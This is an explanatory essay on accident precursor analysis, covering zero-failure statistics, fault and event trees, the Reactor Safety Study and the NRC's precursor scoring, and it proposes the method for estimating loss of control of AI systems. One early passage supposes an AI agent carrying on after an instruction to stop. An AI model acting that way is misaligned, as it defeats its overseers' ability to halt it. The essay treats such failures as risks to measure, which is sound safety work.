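# Precursor analysis for failures that have never happened

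## What a precursor is, and why a clean record says little

Accident precursor analysis estimates how likely a rare disaster is by studying smaller failures that resemble its beginnings. Engineers use it in industries such as nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and chemical manufacturing, where the worst accidents are too harmful to wait for and too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood by counting them. An analyst collects partial failures and close calls, works out how much further each would have had to go to become a disaster, and combines the results into an estimate of the disaster's likelihood.

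That disaster is the terminal failure, the worst outcome under study, after which there is little or no chance to learn and try again. Most organisations learn by trial and error, but Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that some accidents are too harmful for this. How terminal a failure is depends partly on who would learn from it. Reactor operators around the world learned from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but an accidental nuclear war might leave few people able to learn anything.

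For a nuclear reactor, analysts usually study core damage. The core holds the uranium fuel, which overheats and may melt if cooling is insufficient. This can happen even after the reactor is shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat, at first several per cent of the reactor's full power and still around one per cent some hours later. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and many of the pumps, valves and instruments need electricity. A plant that has shut down no longer generates its own, so it draws on the grid, or on emergency diesel generators if the grid fails. A loss of outside power is therefore an initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. The diesels are a barrier, which is any technical or human safeguard that can stop such a sequence. Losses of outside power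 happen often enough to count. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) uses US data that put them at about three per hundred reactor-years.

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a language model, that works towards a goal through a series of actions. It issues a command to a computer, receives the result, selects the next step, and may continue for hours with little human checking. Each attempt at a goal is called a run. For a project that develops AI systems, the terminal failure would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. If an agent carries on after an instruction to stop, but staff can simply unplug the machine it runs on, that is not loss of control, though the agent may have completed some of the steps that lead to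 it.

### Precursors, near misses and warning signs

Definitions of a precursor vary in breadth. In *The Accident Precursors Project*, the National Academy of Engineering (2004) deliberately chose a broad one: the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This covers a failed pump, an earthquake and, at a stretch, a careless company culture. The academy preferred a narrower one for its workshop. *A Note on Definitions* (2004), which it gave to participants, limits precursors to events in the accident chain, so that people could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without having to treat the organisation itself as one.

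Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues (2013), in *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs*, defined the narrower idea precisely using Discrete Event Systems, a mathematical framework that describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. In this framework, an accident is the end of a sequence of events, and a precursor is such a sequence cut short. If the full sequence is "grid fails, diesels fail, batteries run flat, core overheats", then both "grid fails" and "grid fails, diesels fail" are precursors.

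Some faults go unnoticed because nothing has yet called on the failed equipment. Suppose a technician tests a plant's emergency diesel generators and finds that they would not have started at any time in the past month. The grid never failed during that month, so no accident sequence began. Saleh and colleagues call such a dormant fault an accident pathogen and recommend distinguishing it from a precursor. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, use the similar example of a failed emergency power system at a nuclear plant, but concede that most people count pathogens as precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has run a precursor programme since 1979, also does so. The definition they quote from it includes any observed event or condition that could lead to core damage in combination with further, postulated events. This wider usage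 is better for estimating probabilities, because a month without working diesels adds risk whether or not the grid fails. A precursor is therefore an event or condition that completes part of a route to the terminal failure.

Some organisations count an event as a precursor only if it reaches a set level of severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a high threshold misses dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one overwhelms analysts with false alarms. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible to write for new or immature technologies. This applies to AI agents.

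Saleh and colleagues also distinguish precursors to accidents that have happened (*ex post*) from precursors to accidents that someone has only postulated (*ex ante*). For a failure with no entry in the record, every precursor is *ex ante*, so someone has to imagine how the failure could happen before anyone can recognise a precursor to it.

A near miss is a precursor in which an accident sequence began and a safeguard, or luck, stopped it. Many writers reserve "near miss" for sequences that nearly finished. *A Note on Definitions* describes a progression that needed only one more event to become an accident, while Gnoni and Saleh admit that the cutoff is somewhat subjective. It is simpler to count every interrupted sequence as a near miss and score how close it came to an accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, gives two cases that show why it matters whether a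 safeguard or luck stopped the sequence. A driver runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nothing, because no other car happened to be crossing. At the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s, a steam pipe broke and hurt nobody, because the workers were at lunch. No safeguard worked in either case, and a repeat could easily injure someone.

"Warning sign" is the loosest of these terms. It covers any observation that ought to raise one's estimate of the danger, whether or not it forms part of a route to failure. A leading indicator is a quantity that people measure before a failure because they expect it to rise as the failure becomes more likely. A common example is a backlog of overdue maintenance, which may make many accidents more probable without being a step in any particular one. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, treats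 a leading indicator as a sign that some assumption on which the safety of the design rests has broken or become dangerously weak. Leveson is sceptical of collecting numbers in the hope that some will prove useful. NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, and none of them helped to predict it.

### What zero failures can prove

If a system has run for a long time without the terminal failure, that is some evidence that the failure is unlikely, and statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence is.

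Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. If *n* trials are independent and all have the same *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), and since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean record is therefore compatible with any *p* below about 3/*n*, and would be surprising if *p* were higher. This bound is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations.

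A record of 80 failure-free years, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, does not exclude an annual failure probability of up to about 3.7%. That bound is the solution to (1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05 (the shortcut, 3/80, gives 3.75%). At a rate of 3.7%, the failure would happen once every 27 years on average, with about a 31% chance of it in the next decade. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 a year by waiting would take some 30,000 failure-free years.

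Laplace's rule of succession gives a best estimate rather than an upper bound. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any evidence. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability of failure on the next trial is then 1/(*n* + 2). For 80 clean years that is 1/82, or 1.2%. Under the same prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next 80 years is almost exactly a half.

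Much of that figure comes from the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral and found that they lead to very different answers when there are zero failures. Replacing Laplace's uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, halves the estimate for the 80-year case to 0.6%. Other priors in the same family bring it as close to zero as one likes. All of these priors put half their weight on values of *p* above 50%, though hardly anyone believes a rare disaster is that likely.

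Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. An established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. The new one has been given to 167 patients with no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead started with a prior centred on the old agent's risk, and got a 95% bound of 0.11% from the same 167 patients. The difference comes entirely from what they already knew about a similar drug. For a terminal failure there is often no similar case, so background knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

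All these calculations, even the cautious ones, assume that future trials will be like past ones. Leveson points out that historical data support an estimate only while design and use stay close to what they were. The assumed rate of trouble for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The same problem can arise with an actual run of successes. On several space shuttle flights before *Challenger*, hot gas leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets. All of those flights returned safely, but they launched in warmer weather than *Challenger* did. Corcoran observes that sufficiently cold weather on any of those days would have destroyed the vehicle.

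AI agents strain the assumption further. Suppose a developer logs a million runs of one model without a serious failure. The rule of three bounds the rate at three per million runs, but if the developer then makes a million runs a day, that bound still permits three failures a day. And it applies only to that model on that mix of tasks. A new model, or the same one with access to more tools, starts a new series of trials. (For failures that could kill the people keeping the record there is a further bias, survivorship, because only survivors are around to look back on it.)

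### The identity behind the method

Precursor analysis gets round the empty record by splitting the rate of the terminal failure into parts. List the kinds of precursor through which the failure could come, so that each possible accident belongs to exactly one kind. Then

$$\lambda_F = \sum_i \lambda_i \, p_i$$

where λ_F is the rate of the terminal failure, λ_i is the rate at which precursors of kind *i* occur, and p_i is the probability that a precursor of that kind goes on to the terminal failure. This is bookkeeping and holds for any system, provided the list is complete and the kinds do not overlap. If an analyst enters one blackout under both "grid failure" and "diesel failure", the sum counts its risk twice. If the list leaves out a route, the sum comes out too low by whatever that route contributes.

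Some invented numbers for a system with 80 clean years show how it works.

| Kind of precursor | Times in 80 years | Rate per year | Chance of going on to failure | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 40 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0001 |
| Occasional | 12 | 0.15 | 1 in 500 | 0.0003 |
| Rare and severe | 1 | 0.0125 | 1 in 20 | 0.0006 |
| All kinds | 53 | | | 0.001 |

The total is about 0.1% a year, far below the 3.7% that the clean record alone could not rule out. The estimate is narrower because it uses 53 events that the count of failures ignored. But more than half of the total comes from a single severe event, and one event in 80 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 3,000 years to one in 14 years. At the top of that range the total rises to about 0.4%, which is still a useful narrowing if the column of probabilities is credible.

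For each kind of precursor, we need to estimate how often it occurs and how likely it is to lead to the failure. Estimating the rate is mainly a matter of counting the events and dividing by the exposure, which is the amount of operation (reactor-years, flights, agent runs) in which they could have occurred. This requires people to notice and report the events. The probability of going on to the failure is harder to estimate because nobody has ever seen the last step. But the later steps are mostly failures of individual barriers, and there are separate records of how those barriers perform. For example, the staff of a nuclear plant that has never had core damage have still started its emergency diesel generators many times, and they know how often the generators failed to start.

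Entering a cautious upper bound wherever a number is missing can distort a risk estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when an analyst combines several rule-of-three bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. An upper bound can also make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disease came out at 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and at 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate.

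Leveson raises a deeper objection. Software and human decisions do not fail at random as a diesel engine does, and Leveson holds that assigning exact probabilities to their failures is impossible. She recommends asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life and, if so, guarding against it. That is sound advice for deciding what to protect, but it cannot show whether the danger has doubled since last year. Still, Three Mile Island gives the objection some force. Relief valves had stuck open at reactors before 1979, so analysts could have counted that precursor. But according to Corcoran, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms, or that they would cut the flow of water to a core that was short of it. An analyst of the time could have had the rate of stuck valves exactly right and still have put the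 chance of a meltdown far too low, because nobody had thought to include the operators' mistakes in the sequence of events.

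## Mapping the routes to failure with fault trees and event trees

Analysts have to write down a sequence of events before they can estimate its probability, and they use two kinds of diagram to do so. An event tree works forward from an initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier. A fault tree works back from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Most analyses use both. For instance, analysts might use an event tree to set out what could happen after a loss of outside power, and fault trees to estimate the probability that each barrier fails.

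### Building an event tree

An imaginary nuclear plant has two backup diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps alone. It loses outside power 0.03 times a year, about the US average; the other numbers here are illustrative. The analyst lists the barriers in the order the plant would need them and turns each into a yes-or-no question. Does at least one diesel start and keep running? If not, do the staff restore power from some source before the core overheats? Each diesel fails with probability 0.03, and the staff fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1.

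Each question splits the path in two, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. If the diesels fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009.

| Path after losing outside power | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.03 × 0.9991 | 0.02997 | Core safe |
| Both diesels fail, staff restore power in time | 0.03 × 0.0009 × 0.9 | 0.0000243 | Core safe |
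| Both diesels fail, staff do not restore power in time | 0.03 × 0.0009 × 0.1 | 0.0000027 | Core damage |

The plant would suffer core damage by this route 2.7 times in a million years. The near miss in the middle row would happen nine times as often.

Every probability after the first is conditional on what has already happened. The 0.1 is the chance that the staff fail to restore power when the grid is down and both diesels have failed. Conditions may then be much worse than usual, because a storm that brought down the power lines may also have blocked the roads.

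### Building a fault tree

Plants test their diesels often enough to estimate the 0.03 directly. Many barriers have no such record of failing as a whole, so the analyst builds a fault tree for them. The tree starts from the top event, the failure the analyst wants to explain, here "no power from either diesel". The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events, which are faults for which there are data, such as a pump that does not start.

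Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. The plant loses emergency power only if both diesels fail, so the top gate is an AND gate. Below it, each diesel has an OR gate, because a bad starter motor, a loss of cooling or a lack of usable fuel would each disable it. If the inputs are independent, the probability of an AND gate's output is the product of the input probabilities. For an OR gate, it is close to their sum if they are small.

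The analyst then looks for cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if it stops being enough when any one event is taken away. Let *A* and *B* stand for the faults peculiar to each diesel, and suppose that both diesels draw on one tank, with *F* standing for contaminated fuel in it. Writing OR as addition and AND as multiplication,

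$$\text{top event} = (A + F)(B + F) = AB + F$$

Multiplying out also gives *AF* and *BF*, but these drop out because *F* alone is sufficient. The minimal cut sets are therefore {*A*, *B*} and {*F*}. The set {*F*} is the important finding, because one fault can cause a failure that appears to require two.

To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the sets:

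$$P(\text{top event}) \approx \sum_k \prod_{i \in C_k} p_i$$

where *C*ₖ is the *k*th minimal cut set and *p*ᵢ the probability of basic event *i*. This assumes that the basic events are independent, and it slightly overcounts cases in which two cut sets occur together. Real plants need software to do it. The generic pressurised-water reactor model that Ayoub and colleagues built, which deliberately leaves out component-level detail, has 11 event trees, 77 fault trees and 249 basic events. These yield more than two million cut sets.

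### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could only ask experts how likely the worst reactor accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts estimated around one in a million per reactor-year, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

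Fifteen years later the commission tried to calculate the risk. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of some 60 people for three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. US commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only core-melt rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year.

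The team examined one pressurised-water reactor and one boiling-water reactor in detail. The event trees for the pressurised-water reactor had about 130,000 paths, most of which made no physical sense. After a large pipe break, for example, seven yes-or-no questions give 128 possible paths. But if electric power has failed, none of the emergency pumps can run, so the tree does not need a separate question for each pump. Removing such branches left 17 paths. Across all the trees, this pruning left about 650. The team then dropped paths that were far less likely than others with similar outcomes, which left 78.

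The team used fault trees to calculate the probabilities that whole systems would fail. The calculations used data on pumps, valves and pipes, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance workers. Much of the data came from outside the nuclear industry.

The team estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors operating. It put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year. Worldwide, core melts have since been more frequent than the central estimate. That estimate was some 300 times lower than the clean record could support by itself, so nearly all of the reassurance came from the trees and the component data. The team had enough operating experience to check its predictions for two systems, and the observed failure rates were within about a factor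 of two of those predictions. This is decent evidence that fault trees can work for single systems, but the check could not reveal a path missing from an event tree.

The report's summary for the public was more confident than that. It compared the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people with the chance that a meteorite would do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, recounts that some officials had wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and concedes that the summary's assurance hid the underlying uncertainty.

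### What the Lewis committee accepted and rejected

In 1977 the commission appointed a panel of seven, including past critics and past defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel reported the next year in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The panel accepted the method, arguing that fault trees and event trees are an application of logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. It also accepted the use of expert judgement for individual steps, comparing it to the odds on racehorses, which match the results well over many races. Nobody on Rasmussen's team had simply guessed the probability of a core melt. The panel was more worried about steps that nobody had any experience with, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

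The committee rejected the study's stated precision, a factor of five, as too small. It could not say what the right factor was, or even whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Some of the study's assumptions were cautious and others were optimistic, and there was no good way to balance them. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when asked on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

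The committee also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not review them properly, and it called the public summary a poor description of the report. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

One reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, defended the central estimate. It drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. The reply came from Science Applications, a company that had helped to quantify the original trees and so was hardly neutral. Even so, the reply largely agreed with the critics about uncertainty, finding the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13.

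### When barriers fail together

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 is correct only if the failure of one diesel doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Two diesels of the same make, in the same building, with the same maintenance crew, are unlikely to meet that condition. A flood, a bad batch of fuel or an incorrect repair procedure could disable both. When several barriers fail together for a shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure.

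A simple way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which Ayoub and colleagues use. It assumes that a fraction β of each diesel's failures comes from causes that disable both. If *q* is the probability that one diesel fails, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

These are the two cut sets from the fault tree, with *F* now covering every shared cause as well as bad fuel. With β at 5%, shared causes contribute 0.0015 and separate faults 0.0008, so the probability that both diesels fail is about 0.0023. The chance of core damage rises from 2.7 to about 6.9 in a million per year. This result is sensitive to β, which Ayoub and colleagues allow to range from 2% to 20%.

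| Share of diesel failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.0015 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 0.0023 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 0.0066 | 20 |

Shared causes also limit what extra equipment can achieve. A third identical diesel would make core damage 33 times less likely if failures were independent, but if 5% of failures come from causes that disable all three, it lowers the likelihood only from 6.9 to 4.6 in a million.

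Rasmussen's team thought that shared causes between systems were a manageable problem. Of the 78 paths that remained after pruning, 51 involved the failure of only one system or component, and the rest involved just six pairs of systems. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, because the team had looked for shared causes only on paths it had already judged likely enough to keep, and a shared cause could make a discarded path likely enough to matter.

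The committee's harshest criticism concerned control rods. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. It put the chance of a single rod failing at one in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion, which the team used as a lower bound. For an upper bound, it assumed that all three fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, which gives one in a million. It then took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds, and got one in a billion. The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, yet using it made the estimate a thousand times smaller than the upper bound. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 500 times higher than the team's figure.

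The committee preferred an estimate based on a real event. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, staff had found the rapid shutdown system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 1.5 per thousand reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 6 in 100,000. That is four or five times the study's estimate for the system. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the study's lower figure is compatible with it.

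### Missing routes and human action

Rasmussen's team could reasonably argue that it had found the important routes. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and engineers know the short list of physical conditions that can make fuel overheat, so they can start from that list and work outwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can yet specify the failures of advanced AI systems in advance in this way.

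Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but an analyst can try to show that the missing routes add little to the risk. The committee's threshold was a doubling of the total risk, and in the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that large. Some members found this reassuring, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

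The doubters could point to a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975. Human error started the fire, which knocked out several safety systems that were meant to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves. The only pump still supplying water to the core was meant for another purpose and was too small to keep the core cooled in the long run. Workers repaired the valves in time. Yet the finished study, published seven months later, did not identify fire as an important way for accidents to start. The committee was also not convinced that earthquakes and human error contributed as little to starting accidents as the study concluded.

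The builders of Browns Ferry had broken rules on keeping cables for separate safety systems apart. A tree drawn from a plant's design cannot show this kind of fault, because the design describes the plant as it should be. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, makes the same complaint about later nuclear risk assessments. It argues that these assessments assume plants always meet safety requirements, though plants report more than a thousand violations a year.

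Human action can raise or lower a risk estimate. Operators may start an accident, disable equipment during maintenance, or make things worse while following the rules. They may also improvise a rescue, as they did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues thought that the study had probably given operators too little credit for rescues and might also have missed sequences in which their mistakes mattered. They saw no easy way to balance the two. Estimates of operator performance are still uncertain. Ayoub and colleagues put the chance that operators fail to get a broken diesel running again between 8% and 80%.

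Analysts can also treat a failure with a definite cause as if it were random. The study calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a one in 300 chance of ending in a core melt. It assumed that the last four relief valves could have failed at any moment, with an average time to failure equal to the five and a half hours actually observed. The valves failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of covering 500 on the next tank.

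### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

The main attraction of fault trees and event trees is that analysts can calculate small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of an accident that needs three independent events, each with a probability of one in a hundred. The accident has a probability of one in a million, but each event is common enough to study. In 10,000 trials, an observer would see the first event about 100 times and the first two together about once, while the chance of an accident would be only 1%.

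Errors multiply too. To see by how much, the analyst gives each input a range instead of a single value. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Suppose that in the two-diesel example, with no shared causes, the analyst is 90% sure of the rate of power losses to within a factor of 1.25, of the diesels' failure probability to within a factor of 2, and of the chance of not restoring power to within a factor of 3. The corresponding factor *k* for the result is given by

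$$\ln k = \sqrt{(\ln 1.25)^2 + (2\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 1.78$$

so *k* is about 6. Instead of 2.7 in a million, the analyst should report a range from about 0.5 to 16 in a million.

The ln 2 is multiplied by 2 because both diesels are the same model, so an analyst who underestimates the failure probability of one will underestimate the other by the same amount. Treating the two errors as unrelated would reduce *k* to about 4.4 and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

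The range is also lopsided. Its median is 2.7 in a million, but the high values pull the mean up to about 4.9 in a million. The mean is the right figure for estimating how many accidents to expect across a fleet of plants. The Reactor Safety Study gave medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers had mistaken them for means and so underestimated the predicted risk.

Once a tree contains OR gates, there is usually no simple formula for the range, so analysts use simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the answers is the uncertainty in the result.

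That spread covers only the uncertainties the analyst entered. The study's team did not carry the uncertainty about the control rods through to its final results. It also extended its results from two reactors to 100 without widening the range, although reactors differ significantly. The boiling-water reactor in the study, for example, had an automatic pump trip that made one type of core melt ten times less likely, and many others lacked one. Simulation cannot make up for a missing branch either, because the computer only draws values for what is in the tree.

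### Ranking weaknesses

Lewis and colleagues concluded that trees are more useful for comparing accident sequences than for finding the absolute risk. In the two-diesel plant, with 5% of failures shared, eliminating the shared causes would cut the risk of core damage from 6.9 to 2.4 in a million, while halving each diesel's separate faults would cut it only to 5.1. If the true rate of power losses is ten times higher than the analyst thinks, all these figures rise tenfold, but eliminating the shared causes would still reduce the risk more.

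A ranking can be wrong too. If the shared fraction is below about 3%, which Ayoub and colleagues consider plausible, the separate faults become the larger problem. The ranking also omits any route that nobody has drawn. Still, an error that affects every sequence equally doesn't change their ranking, though it does change their absolute probabilities.

The Reactor Safety Study had already proved useful in this way. It identified a check valve problem as the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurised-water reactor, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned. The study also ranked small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) among the important sources of risk. The committee complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this ranking. Six months later, a transient, a small leak and human error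 combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island.

Where there were too few data to estimate a probability, the committee advised analysts to draw the tree anyway, give bounds where they could, and leave the rest unquantified. It also urged them to analyse each precursor in the same way when it appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the regulator's precursor programme partly to that recommendation.

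## How the US nuclear regulator scores events by how close they came

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recalls that after the accident people wanted to know how close other events had come to damaging a core. For the first study, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The basic method has not changed since. Analysts enter what went wrong into the plant's event trees and fault trees and recalculate the chance of core damage.

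### Two kinds of score

If an initiating event occurred, the score is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the core would have been damaged given that event and the state of the plant. If a safeguard was out of order but was not needed during that time, the score is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) due to the fault over the time it lasted.

The imaginary two-diesel plant can illustrate both. If, as before, 5% of diesel failures have a shared cause, the probability that both diesels fail is 0.0023. The probability that the staff fail to restore power in time is 0.1.

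Suppose the plant loses outside power and one diesel does not start. Both of these things have happened, so the analyst gives each a probability of 1. The second diesel would ordinarily fail 3% of the time, but the first failure may have a shared cause, which makes the second more likely:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = \frac{P(\text{both fail})}{P(\text{first fails})} = \frac{0.0023}{0.03} \approx 0.077$$

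$$\text{CCDP} = 0.077 \times 0.1 \approx 0.008$$

That is about one in 130. If mechanics later found that the fault was specific to the first diesel, the second diesel's chance of failing would return to 0.03 and the score would fall to 0.003.

The score would be above zero even if both diesels had started. Analysts enter failures as they occurred, but assign the usual probability of failure to equipment that worked. With both diesels running, the CCDP would be 0.0023 × 0.1, or 0.00023. The score therefore estimates how often core damage would follow if the same event happened many times.

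Now suppose that one diesel is broken for 90 days and the grid never fails. The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, so it could expect 0.03 × 90/365, or 0.0074, losses in that time. Each would have led to core damage with probability 0.0077, compared with 0.00023 if the diesel had been in working order. The fault is responsible only for the difference:

$$\Delta\text{CDP} = 0.03 \times \frac{90}{365} \times (0.0077 - 0.00023) \approx 0.000055$$

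This is 5.5 in 100,000. The score grows in proportion to the length of the fault, up to a maximum that NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021) gives as one year. A diesel that had been broken for three years would therefore get the same score as one broken for one year.

Faults can also overlap, which the NRC calls a windowed event. Suppose the other diesel was out for planned maintenance for five of the 90 days. A loss of power on one of those five days would have left the plant with no diesel, and the chance of core damage would have been 0.1. Those five days raise the score to 9.3 in 100,000 and account for more than 40% of it.

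Analysts must avoid counting maintenance twice, because the standard models already include some. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a model in which each diesel generator is out for maintenance about 1.5% of the time, or some 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was out for only 15 hours of that time, the model already covers the overlap. But if one was broken for 15 days and the other was out for seven of them, the analyst has to calculate the overlap separately.

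According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is generally a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. It is an "important" precursor if the score is at least one in 10,000, and a "significant" one if it is at least one in 1,000. The agency includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress. The imaginary plant's power loss would be a significant precursor. Its 90-day diesel fault would be a precursor but not an important one.

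The threshold for counting an initiating event as a precursor can be higher than one in a million. Many reactor shutdowns are routine, and the NRC does not want to count them all. It therefore calculates what each plant would score for a permanent loss of feedwater (which carries heat away from the reactor) or of the condenser (which turns the steam back into water). If the higher of these two scores is above one in a million, it becomes that plant's threshold. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that shut down the reactor and cut off outside power to one of its two sets of safety equipment. The fire scored six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor. A broken pump with the same score would have been one, because the higher threshold applies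 only to initiating events.

### From event report to published score

US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from their licence conditions. The NRC also stations inspectors at every plant, and penalties for failing to report are severe. Sattison, whose laboratory helped build the programme's models, considered compliance "virtually absolute".

Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports first and screen out about 85% of them. They keep a report if the reactor shut down with complications, if an event occurred that could start an accident (such as a loss of outside power or a coolant leak), or if a safety system could not perform its function. They can also keep any other event that, in their experience, might have led to core damage.

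An analyst at the NRC then reviews the remaining events. Often a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions shows that an event falls below the threshold. In other cases, the analyst drops an event because the equipment would have worked. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, staff found an air pocket in the pipes of an emergency cooling system and declared the system inoperable. A later study concluded that the system would have worked, so the analyst dropped the event.

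A fault can also score low because it was brief. In May 2024 the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee had one half of its residual heat removal system out for maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve in the other half. The operator reopened it four minutes later. Inspectors gave the mistake their lowest rating, and the precursor analyst accepted it. That is reasonable, since an accident was very unlikely to begin in those four minutes. However, the operator might have taken hours to notice. Analysts allow for the chance that a diesel that started might have failed to start, but they use the actual length of a fault. A quickly corrected mistake therefore scores close to zero, even if it reveals a weakness that could cause a longer fault.

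Many degraded safeguards already have a score before they reach the analyst. When a plant's poor performance causes a fault, NRC inspectors rate it by colour under a separate programme. Green means a ΔCDP below one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. The precursor analyst normally uses that rating, but makes a separate calculation if the reactor shut down, if the inspectors did not consider an overlapping fault, or if poor performance did not cause the fault.

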